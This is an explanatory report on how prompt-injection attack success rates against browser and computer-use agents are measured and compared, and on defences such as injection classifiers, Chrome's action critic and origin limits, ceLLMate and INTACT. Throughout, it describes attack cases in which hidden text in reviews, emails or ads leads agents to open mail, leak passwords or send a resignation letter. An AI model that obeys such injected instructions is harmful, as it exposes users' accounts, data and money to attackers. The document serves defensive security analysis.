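Researchers estimate how often an attack would work by attacking an agent many times and calculating the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Published rates for browser agents and similar systems range from zero to almost 80%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how testers count.

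### Attempts, scenarios and successes

Suppose a tester builds ten online shops, puts a malicious review in each, and sends an agent to every shop ten times. The agent follows a review's instructions on eight of the 100 visits, so the attack success rate per attempt is 8%. The rate per scenario is the share of shops where at least one attempt worked. That rate is 10% if all eight successes happened in one shop, and 80% if they happened in eight different shops.

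The tester also has to define success. An agent might follow instructions in a review and open the user's mail, then stop before sending anything. The attack succeeded if the tester counts any obedience to those instructions, but not if the tester counts only stolen messages.

The choice of attacks matters just as much, especially whether the attacker adapts by changing the text after each failure. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AI browsers and assistant extensions, counting an attack as successful if the agent clicked a hidden link. Every product blocked all the simple attacks made from templates. But when a language model rewrote the malicious pages using feedback from each attempt, even the best products failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round.

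These are preliminary results from a single author, so the exact percentages need confirmation. But they show why a perfect score against a list of known attacks is weak evidence of safety.

### What the public competition counted

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote text to go somewhere an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email or part of a web page, and saw how the agent responded.

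Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Attacks therefore succeeded in 12.8% of submissions, or 3.2% of attempts. The paper calculates its rates from attempts, and those for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

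In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the requirements for the final answer. Opus 4.5 met them in about a quarter of the cases where it carried out the action. Users who lose money gain little from being told about the payment afterwards, so for many purposes the relevant figure is how often the agent carried out the harmful action, whether or not it hid it.

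Only eight of the competition's 41 scenarios resemble the work of a browser agent. The others tested coding agents and agents that call tools for tasks such as shopping or managing email. In the browser-like scenarios, the agent looked at screenshots of simple web pages, such as a booking system, and used a mouse and keyboard. The attacks were in places such as advertisements and sidebars. The attack success rate across these eight scenarios was 3.13%, but it reached 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Opus 4.5 it was 1.1%, about double that model's overall rate.

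Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But "upper bound" is too strong, because the rates average the work of beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. An expert who attacked one model for a month could do much better than the average.

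### One model, eight figures

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks and gave the attacker up to 100 attempts. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension in November 2025. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked against at least one model in the competition, testing them on every model, including Opus 4.5.

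| Test of Opus 4.5 | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, all scenarios | Successful attempts | 0.5% |
| Competition, screen-based scenarios | Successful attempts | 1.1% |
| Competition, all scenarios | Scenarios broken at least once | 35.1% |
| Rerun of earlier successful attacks | Successful attacks | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks | Success with one attempt | 4.7% |
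| Gray Swan's strong attacks | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Chrome extension without safeguards | Successful attacks | 8.0% |
| Chrome extension with new safeguards | Successful attacks | 1.4% |

All eight figures can be correct. The rate rises when testers use attacks that have already worked elsewhere, and it rises much further when they count a scenario as broken after one success in many tries. A company could truthfully advertise that this model resists 99.5% of attacks, even though attackers broke it in more than a third of scenarios.

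Attack success also depends on the type of agent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test that allowed 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. With safeguards on, that share was still 57.1%.

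### Anthropic's browser figures since August 2025

Anthropic has published attack success rates for browser use since it first released Claude for Chrome, but it has changed the test since then. Figures within each row below can therefore be compared, but comparisons between rows are often misleading. The 2026 figures are for models with "thinking" on, meaning they write out their reasoning before they act.

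| Date | Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | First preview of the extension | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
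| July 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

The August figures, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, apply to an "autonomous mode" in which the extension acted without asking the user. Anthropic advised against using that mode, and the default settings required confirmation before risky actions such as purchases.

In November, Anthropic switched to an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Safeguards had more than halved the attack success rate in August, but against the new attacker the extension's original safeguards reduced it only from 13.8% to 10.7% for the older model Sonnet 4, and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5. The tests differed in other ways too, but this would be expected if the safeguards had worked mainly against familiar attacks. New safeguards reduced the rates to 2.0% for Sonnet 4 and 1.4% for Opus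 4.5. Anthropic described the result as a rate of about 1% and said this was still a meaningful risk.

Anthropic changed its test between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, so the jump from 8.0% to 31.5% doesn't mean that the newer model was four times as easy to deceive. By May 2026, the test used attacks by professional red-teamers, people paid to find weaknesses, in 129 web environments that weren't used to train the models. A program checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, which raises the rate because a real agent might never scroll down to a malicious review.

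VentureBeat took the 0.5% press figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, repeats the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 but gives 0.08% with safeguards, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the safeguards changed between the two tests. The July figure is for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest combination of safeguards, which filters what the agent reads and can also block its actions.

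Comparisons within the July test are more reliable, because the models faced the same number of environments and attempts under the same rules. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time, far less often than on Opus 4.8. But newer and more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks on Mythos 5, a more powerful model, succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. VentureBeat's table from May lists a rate of 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Turning off thinking cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8% but slightly raised it for Opus 5.

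Which column of the July test applies depends on the safeguards a user has. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always filters incoming text, so the rate without safeguards doesn't apply to its users. Those who don't choose auto mode have this filter but not the safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, and the card gives no browser figure for that setting. VentureBeat points out that developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models don't get the product's safeguards. For them, the 3.7% rate measured without safeguards is a better starting estimate than zero.

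Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one Anthropic model with different safeguards. In September, their *System Card* (2026) described that model as the company's most robust yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. The benchmark covers coding, tools and general computer use, so the claim is only indirect evidence about browsers.

### How much to read into a rate of zero

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is the most optimistic reading of the July result. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments, with or without thinking.

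Even a perfect score doesn't prove that attackers can never succeed. If they could break 2.3% of all comparable environments, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence limit is about 2.3% of environments. This calculation treats each environment as one trial because ten attempts in one environment provide much less information than one attempt in each of ten. Treating all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would give a limit ten times lower.

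A more serious doubt is how much the red-teamers adapted their attacks to Opus 5, or to auto mode. Anthropic says that the attackers in its tests refine their methods by interacting with the model, but it also describes the browser environments as already containing the attacks. For its coding test, Anthropic says the attacker trained against earlier models before it faced the new ones. An attack designed for an older model may fail on a newer one simply because it is out of date.

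Anthropic has used a live bug bounty to address this problem, paying outsiders to attack its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card. The zero result is good evidence that Opus 5 in auto mode resists attacks that fooled the unprotected Opus 4.8 in almost a third of attempts. It is much weaker evidence that Opus 5 would resist someone who spends weeks looking for an attack that works on it.

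### What other companies have published

VentureBeat compared the safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by late spring 2026, and found no browser figures from the other three that were comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link a model to other services, and only attacks OpenAI already knew about. Google claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Meta's protective software reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark, but that test didn't involve a browser. VentureBeat didn't include Perplexity.

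OpenAI's model scored 0.963 for robustness, where higher is better. If that means the model resisted 96.3% of the attacks, then 3.7% succeeded, the same as Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards. But OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of connection, while Anthropic used professional attackers on web pages, so the equal numbers aren't evidence that the two models are equally safe.

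The outside benchmark allows a fairer comparison, but it isn't specific to browsers. Gray Swan built it with government institutes and AI developers, using 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well on several models. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the test.

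Anthropic has an interest in publishing that comparison, but the difference is large. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. This part of the method therefore didn't favour Claude. Anthropic also warns that the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable, because participants wrote the attacks to target that model, among others.

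### INFUSE and the effect of the surrounding software

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much higher average attack success rate of 19.6%, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. It tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in places such as files and program output.

These agents worked through a command line, not a browser, and the average gives old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo the same weight as recent ones. For both reasons, 19.6% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a web page hijacks a current browser agent.

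INFUSE is more useful for showing how the measurement method affects the success rate. The 19.6% comes from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which read records of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent. When programs instead checked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file, the average was 15.4%. GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately with human reviewers, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it tended to miss successful attacks. A panel of three models scored 0.92.

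For some models, the measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge. The model judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2%, but the programs found evidence of success in 11.4% of its runs. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the low figure as a sign of robustness, because many of Sonnet's runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit.

The researchers also tested whether attacks still work when the model stays the same but the software around it changes. They repeated 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test agent, this time using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of that drop may be chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. The rest probably reflects differences in the tools and instructions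 that each product gives its model.

Browser agents differ in how they capture pages and which actions they allow. An attack success rate for Opus 5 in Claude Cowork therefore can't be used as the rate for a homemade agent that runs the same model through Playwright.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A small rate can still add up to a large risk for an agent that meets many attacks. Let `p` be the chance that one attack succeeds, so the chance that it fails is `1 − p`. If each attack is independent of the others, the chance that all `n` attacks fail is `(1 − p)` multiplied by itself `n` times. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

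```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With `p` at 0.5% and `n` at 100, this gives about 39%. Other values show how quickly the risk grows:

| Chance per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Here `n` is the number of attacks the agent reads, which is far smaller than the number of pages. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack and an agent reads 10,000 pages a year. It would encounter about one attack a year, and if 0.5% of attacks succeed, its user would face a yearly risk of about 0.5%. Across a million such users, that would mean about 5,000 successful attacks a year, even though the risk may sound acceptable to one person. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and Google's search of the web for real injections didn't produce a number that could replace it.

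The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which the test results contradict. At 31.5% per attempt, ten independent attempts would break about 98% of environments, or 126 of the 129 in Anthropic's test of Opus 4.8 without safeguards. The attackers broke 81. For Opus 5, the formula predicts about 40 broken environments, and the attackers broke 11. The successes were concentrated in certain environments, so an attack that had worked once was likely to work again, and one that had failed several times would probably keep failing.

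The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk for a single user who keeps meeting the same kind of attack, but it can understate the risk from an adaptive attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

The risks to people who run the same agent are linked, because a page that deceives one copy will probably deceive many others. The total harm could therefore be close to zero for months and then very large in a day. An attack that works on one product can also work on another. In the competition, the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

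It is also a mistake to use a rate that already covers several attempts as `p`. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time. Using 33.6% as `p` and ten as `n` describes ten rounds of ten attempts and predicts a 98% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Even the correct `p`, 4.7% for a single attempt, gives 99% for 100 attempts, which is too high because these attempts weren't independent either.

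### The dispute over the remaining risk

When Anthropic announced its extension in August 2025, Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He could hardly imagine that it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He praised Anthropic for being open about the danger but expected the whole approach to fail.

Anthropic said in November that it had made progress on prompt injection but had not solved it, and that no browser agent is immune. Its stated goal was for agents to eventually handle valuable tasks without significant risk from these attacks.

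Later figures support the claim of progress. Without safeguards, Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in the same browser test, and the outside benchmark suggests the same. In auto mode, one attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5, so there was little room for a difference. The rate Willison objected to is out of date, and his prediction that nobody could build such an agent safely looks less certain than it did when one attack in nine still succeeded despite safeguards.

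His broader objection doesn't depend on that rate. If a model resists 99.9% of attacks, the attacker can keep looking for the other 0.1%. Cohen's results support this view, as does Zenity's theft of an inbox through Claude in Chrome.

The disagreement is partly about how many attempts a real attacker gets. Anthropic argues that its tests favour attackers, since a real one doesn't know the details of the target's setup and risks detection with every failure. This is a good argument about a company's private agent, but a weaker one about a browser extension that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on their own copy and publish only the attack that works. Users would then never encounter the failed attempts that keep the average success rate low. Anthropic might notice an attacker practising, since the model runs on its servers, but its success rates don't measure how often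 it would.

Willison also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks, and Anthropic's default settings in 2025 relied on users to approve sensitive actions. Anthropic's published attack success rates for browser use don't resolve that doubt, because they measure how often an attack gets past the model and the automatic safeguards, not how often a person would click "Allow" on a request that an attacker had caused.

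## Which defences work when the model has been deceived

If attacks on a browser agent sometimes succeed, the user's safety also depends on what a deceived agent is unable to do. A security boundary is a limit that holds whatever the model decides. For example, if the browser profile contains no login for the user's mail, a malicious review can't make the agent read that mail. Other measures, such as training the model to ignore instructions in reviews, only make such a theft less likely. An agent that is logged in to the mail can still read it when the training fails.

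ChatGPT Atlas had both kinds of defence. Its logged-out mode set a boundary by letting the agent work without the user's accounts. Its Watch Mode depended on someone watching, since Fortune described it as helping users stay aware of what the agent was doing on sensitive sites.

A defence can block one action and still leave another way to get the same result. The limit that kept Atlas from pressing Amazon's purchase button didn't stop it from ordering through Amazon's shopping assistant.

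### Why the model can't be the boundary

As Google says in its WebMCP guidance, nobody can guarantee safety inside a model that chooses its actions by probability. A developer can't test every wording of an attack, and the attacker needs only one that was missed. Code that blocks the mail site does so however the attack is worded.

Google divides its advice into deterministic guardrails, which give the same result every time, and probabilistic ones, which depend on a model. The deterministic group includes rejecting any tool output above a set length, restricting the agent to sites the task needs, and asking the user to confirm actions. It also includes instructing the model to heed warnings that a tool's output may contain text from strangers. That instruction seems to belong in the probabilistic group, because the model may disregard it.

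As one probabilistic measure, Google suggests converting untrusted text to Base64, a code made of letters, digits and a few symbols, before the model receives it. An attacker then can't imitate the tags that mark where untrusted text ends. The conversion uses about a third more tokens, and the model still has to decode the text to use it, so it may follow an instruction in the text.

One objection is that a low enough success rate is as good as a boundary for tasks where little can go wrong. The expected loss is the number of attacks the agent reads, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success causes. Suppose an agent reads ten attacks a year and one in 1,000 succeeds. If a successful attack costs the user £20, the expected loss is 20p a year, which few people would bother to avoid. If a successful attack costs £20,000, the expected loss is £200 a year.

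The objection is sound in the 20p case, but the user has to know that a successful attack would cost only £20, and the task alone doesn't determine that. Comet's user asked only for a summary, yet the attacker obtained a password because the agent could also open the mail. An empty browser profile or a missing permission would have kept the harm small. So when an agent can safely rely on a low attack success rate, it is usually because its access is also restricted.

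### How training and classifiers reduce deception

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content that contains injections, and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

While Claude works, classifiers called probes scan the pages and emails it reads. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. A separate classifier compares each action with the user's request before Claude carries it out, and blocks actions that don't match.

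Anthropic's results show why such classifiers aren't a security boundary. The best safeguards from November 2025 worked well in that month's test, but they cut the success rate of later, stronger attacks by professional red-teamers on Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The tests differ in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that the probes detected familiar attacks far better than new ones. With Anthropic's newer probes and the action classifier, no attack in the stronger test succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

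OpenAI has automated the search for new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack Atlas, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Before committing to an attack, the attacker could try a draft in a simulator and read the target agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

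In one of these attacks, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI responded to such attacks by giving all Atlas users a newly trained model, but its account gives no success rates. Less than three weeks later, Zenity reported its own attacks on Atlas, though it may have developed them against the earlier model.

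### Chrome's action checker and origin limits

Google's design for the agent in Chrome places some limits outside the model that reads web pages. Suppose the user asks the agent to order a blue kettle, and a review contains an instruction to open the user's mail. The planning model reads the review and proposes opening the mail site. Before Chrome acts, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic compares the proposal with the user's request.

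Parker explains that the critic receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions in the review can't reach it directly. The critic can veto the action and give the planner feedback. The planner can return control to the user if it fails repeatedly.

The critic is still a model, so it makes a harmful step less likely but can't rule one out, and an attacker can make such a step look useful. If an attacker writes on a fake checkout page that the shop has emailed the user a code, opening the user's email looks like a reasonable part of buying a kettle, and the critic can't read the page to check.

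Chrome's Agent Origin Sets are closer to a boundary. For each task, the design has one set of origins that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds any frame whose origin the agent isn't allowed to read, so a malicious advertisement in that frame never reaches the model. The agent can pass what it has read only to origins where it may type. A fixed check also limits the web addresses the model writes to known, public ones, which makes it much harder to hide stolen text in an address.

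Chrome writes these lists, not the user or the website. It uses a gating function, which sees no untrusted web content, to decide which origins the task needs. When the planner tries to open a new site, a variant of the critic judges whether the site is relevant. A model therefore helps to decide which sites the agent can use, although Chrome's own code enforces the decision.

Google built the design in stages, and the first version tracked only the origins where the agent could click and type. That is consistent with the University of Washington's tests in early 2026, in which Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other sites.

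In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) presents the design to companies and claims that the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly". Parker says only that the combined defences make attacks difficult and costly. Google tests the defences with automated attackers that build malicious websites, and offers outsiders up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's security boundaries. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate or says how many ordinary tasks the limits prevent.

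Origin limits can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted sites. If the user's order requires a number from an email, Chrome must allow both the mail site and the shop. A malicious review could then make the agent copy an email into the shop's page, unless the critic or a confirmation request stopped it.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that an origin also doesn't show who wrote a piece of text. When an advertiser's script writes text directly into the shop's page, the browser assigns that text to the shop, so Chrome's check on frames lets it through.

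### ceLLMate's limits on requests

An agent that needs to comment on a website may have no reason to delete anything there, but an origin limit doesn't distinguish between commenting and deleting. Finer limits are hard to write as rules about clicks, because a point on the screen that holds a delete button on one page may hold a different button on the next.

Even a rule against opening a particular site can fail. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, stopped an agent from going directly to the site Hacker News, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. Their own system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, since a click that changes something on a website has to produce one. For a purchase with a $50 limit, it works as follows:

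1. The shop's developers publish an agent sitemap, which matches each kind of request with its meaning, such as "view cart" or "place order".
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies for those actions. One policy might allow an order only up to a chosen amount.
3. A language model reads the user's request and the policy descriptions, but no untrusted web content. It selects the fewest policies the task needs and sets the amount to $50.
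4. The user reviews the selection in a dialog, changes it if necessary and approves it.
5. During the task, a Chrome extension compares the browser's requests with the policies and blocks any order above $50.

A deceived agent could still place two orders of $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count orders and allow only one.

The researchers tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Three leading models chose exactly the right set of policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. A wrong choice can block part of a task or permit more than the task needs. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. The system also refuses access if the user doesn't name a site, so "buy a coffee maker" gets no permissions.

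To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They replaced it with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, a site for managing program code. The user's task was only to comment on or upvote an issue, but the scripts tried to do things such as delete projects and steal access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the extension enforces its policies, but every attack needed an action that the policies forbade, so the result doesn't show how many real attacks a policy would stop.

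Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. They had to write GitLab's sitemap by hand, and other websites would need their own. If a sitemap leaves out an important action, the user may have no more protection than before.

ceLLMate can't prevent misuse of a permitted action. If its policy allows comments, it doesn't examine what they say, so a deceived agent could publish private information in one.

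### INTACT and the parts of a page

Iqbal's system, INTACT, relies on rules that browsers already apply to the elements of a page, so websites don't have to publish anything. For example, a link can open an address, but plain text can't. An agent that reads the whole page at once can lose the benefit of this distinction, because text in a review may lead it to click a button elsewhere.

INTACT narrows the page to the part that seems relevant, then shows the model one element at a time. The model also receives the user's request and a list of earlier steps, such as typing in a field two elements back, but not the text of any other element. It decides whether the task needs the current element and, if so, whether to click, type or select.

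Software outside the model then applies fixed rules, allowing the step only on that element and only if the element supports it. The kettle review may still convince the model, but the model can then only propose clicking the review itself. The software rejects that click because the review is plain text.

INTACT also asks the user before acting on anything that another company added to the page. It identifies these additions by recording which script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser's usual method missed 58.7% of the elements from other companies.

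Iqbal tested the design on 1,091 of those pages, adding one attack to each and telling the model to follow any instructions it found. When the model read the whole page, 73.1% of the attacks added a step to its plan. With INTACT, 12.8% did, but the software would have rejected those steps or held them for the user's approval.

INTACT was weaker than its average suggests against attacks that supplied their own bait, such as a field with a "Continue" button. These attacks got a step into its plan in 132 of 546 cases, compared with 8 of 545 for attacks with instructions to use some other part of the page. The bait looked harmless to a model that could see nothing else. The bait attacks included instructions to copy data from the page into the attacker's field. INTACT's planner never did so, while the ordinary planner copied the data in 345 cases.

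Iqbal's estimate that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks is probably too low. Nobody carried out the plans. A language model judged whether each one had selected suitable elements, and it was uncertain about roughly a third of them. It reached a verdict on both plans for 611 tasks, and found only the ordinary plan suitable in 40 of these (6.5%).

INTACT's planner also can't compare values in different elements, so it couldn't find the cheapest of several kettles. Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the work in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

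INTACT trusts whatever the website's own server delivers, which on a shop's site usually includes customer reviews. A review's text still couldn't cause a click elsewhere on the page. But if the shop lets reviewers include links, INTACT could follow a malicious one without asking the user. An attacker can also make the task fail by using a decoy to draw the planner to the wrong part of the page.

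### When a user's approval helps

INTACT and ceLLMate leave some decisions to the user, as do Chrome and Claude. If software outside the model enforces the approval request, a deceived model can't skip it, and the protection then depends on the user's answer.

A dialog is informative if it names the action, the data and the destination. Someone who asked about kettles has good reason to refuse "Send the text of this email to shop.example", but not "Click Continue". In Iqbal's test, 101 of the 132 baited attacks that got through led to a proposed click on the attacker's "Continue" button. INTACT records that the button came from another company, but this helps only if the dialog shows it to the user.

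Developers can't rely on the page or the model to describe an action accurately. LayerX relabelled Google Drive's "Share" button as "Request feedback", and Zenity's attack produced a reasonable-looking plan that the user approved. The software should therefore describe the action using the actual command, and show that description in a prompt where a web page's scripts can't click "Allow".

ceLLMate shows its dialog before the agent reads any web page, so no page can influence the dialog's contents. But the user has to judge the limits without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

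Chrome follows fixed rules that make it ask the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, or signs in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Software has to recognise the purchase or message before the agent can pause, and it may miss one.

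Asking the user about every step would produce many dialogs. INTACT's plans for the 1,091 ordinary tasks contained 3,466 steps, about three per task, and each task covered only one page. If INTACT asked only about elements from other companies, it would interrupt the user in 112 tasks, about one in ten.

Many of those interruptions would still be unhelpful. In 58 of the 112 tasks, the agent was responding to a cookie or similar consent notice, and in another 22, the domain treated as an outsider belonged to the site itself. Someone who sees mostly harmless requests will probably start approving them without reading, and may then approve a dangerous one.

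Claude in Chrome's automatic approval reduces the number of permission requests, though users can switch it off. Fewer requests may make each one easier to notice, but the user is never asked about an attack that the classifier wrongly approves.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the automatic check can see the latest screenshot, while Chrome's critic sees no web content. A screenshot may help Anthropic's classifier recognise a suspicious page, but it also lets an attacker put text in front of the classifier.

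Users have similarly asked for Chrome to remember their approval of the connection itself. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal article by a developer of Chrome DevTools MCP, explains that Chrome's permission for remote debugging ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts. The developers replied that they had no simple way to remember approval without also making the user's data easily accessible to other programs on the computer. Playwright's extension already offers this convenience through its token, which a program may steal.

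These studies offer some evidence that software can ask at the right moment, but little that users will answer correctly. Iqbal measured how often INTACT would ask, but neither Iqbal nor Meng and colleagues tested their dialogs on users.

### Matching the defence to the danger

Some defences help against only one of the two dangers, while others limit the harm from both.

| Defence | Against a seized channel | Against a deceived model |
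|---|---|---|
| Secret token and Origin check on the relay | Keep out web pages, and programs that can't get the token | No help |
| Chrome's remote debugging dialog | Makes it harder to connect unnoticed | No help after the user clicks "Allow" |
| Training and injection classifiers | No help if the commands bypass the model | Lower the odds |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | No help if the commands bypass the agent | Lowers the odds |
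| Site limits enforced by the browser or network | Confine the intruder to permitted sites | Confine the agent to permitted sites |
| ceLLMate | Blocks forbidden requests if the intruder can't use developer tools | Blocks forbidden requests, but not misuse of permitted ones |
| INTACT | No help if the commands bypass its software | Keeps text in one element from directing actions on another |
| Approval of each action | Helps if the browser or extension asks, and the user refuses | Helps if the user recognises the harmful action |
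| Separate browser profile | Limits which accounts are in reach | Limits which accounts are in reach |
| Website account with few permissions | Limits what the intruder can do there | Limits what the agent can do there |

Suppose a developer wants an agent to sort bug reports in their company's issue tracker. Logging in requires a code from a phone, so the developer plans to connect the agent to their everyday browser through a relay. Customers can write bug reports, so an attacker can write one too.

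The relay needs a long random token and checks that keep web pages out, but neither stops the model from following instructions in a customer's report.

The developer should also give the agent a separate browser profile instead of the everyday browser. The profile can stay signed in to the tracker, so the developer doesn't need a new code for every task. It should contain no other logins and no extension except the relay's. If the company uses one login for all its services, however, signing in to the tracker may also give the agent access to mail and payroll.

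The separate profile needs its own data directory and browser process. Chrome DevTools MCP can also create browser contexts, which keep separate cookies within one running browser. *When your user is an AI agent* warns that contexts aren't a security boundary, because a CDP client can attach to pages in any of them.

The company can then restrict the profile to the tracker's address through its browser settings or its network. Playwright's origin lists aren't enough, since its developers don't consider them a security boundary. Even with a well-enforced limit, the agent can still read the malicious bug report, because the report is on the permitted site.

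A restricted account on the tracker would help more. It might let the agent read reports, change labels and write comments, but not delete projects or create access tokens. The tracker's server enforces these permissions, so they still apply when an intruder or a deceived agent controls the browser. Berschadski says an employee's agent can't access data that the employee has no permission to see. But an agent using the developer's normal account has every permission the developer has.

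ceLLMate could limit the agent's requests more precisely, but it doesn't suit this relay well. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't use developer tools, whereas a relay that carries CDP commands gives it much of their power.

The agent could still copy a confidential report into a public comment, since its account allows both reading and commenting. The company can prevent this by hiding confidential reports from the account. Otherwise, the developer should approve each public comment in a dialog that shows the full text and where it will appear. The agent can change labels without asking, because a wrong label is easy to fix.

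If the company can't restrict the account and the tracker contains sensitive data, the developer shouldn't connect the agent. Anthropic similarly strongly advises against using its own product, Claude in Chrome, to access work accounts with sensitive company data.
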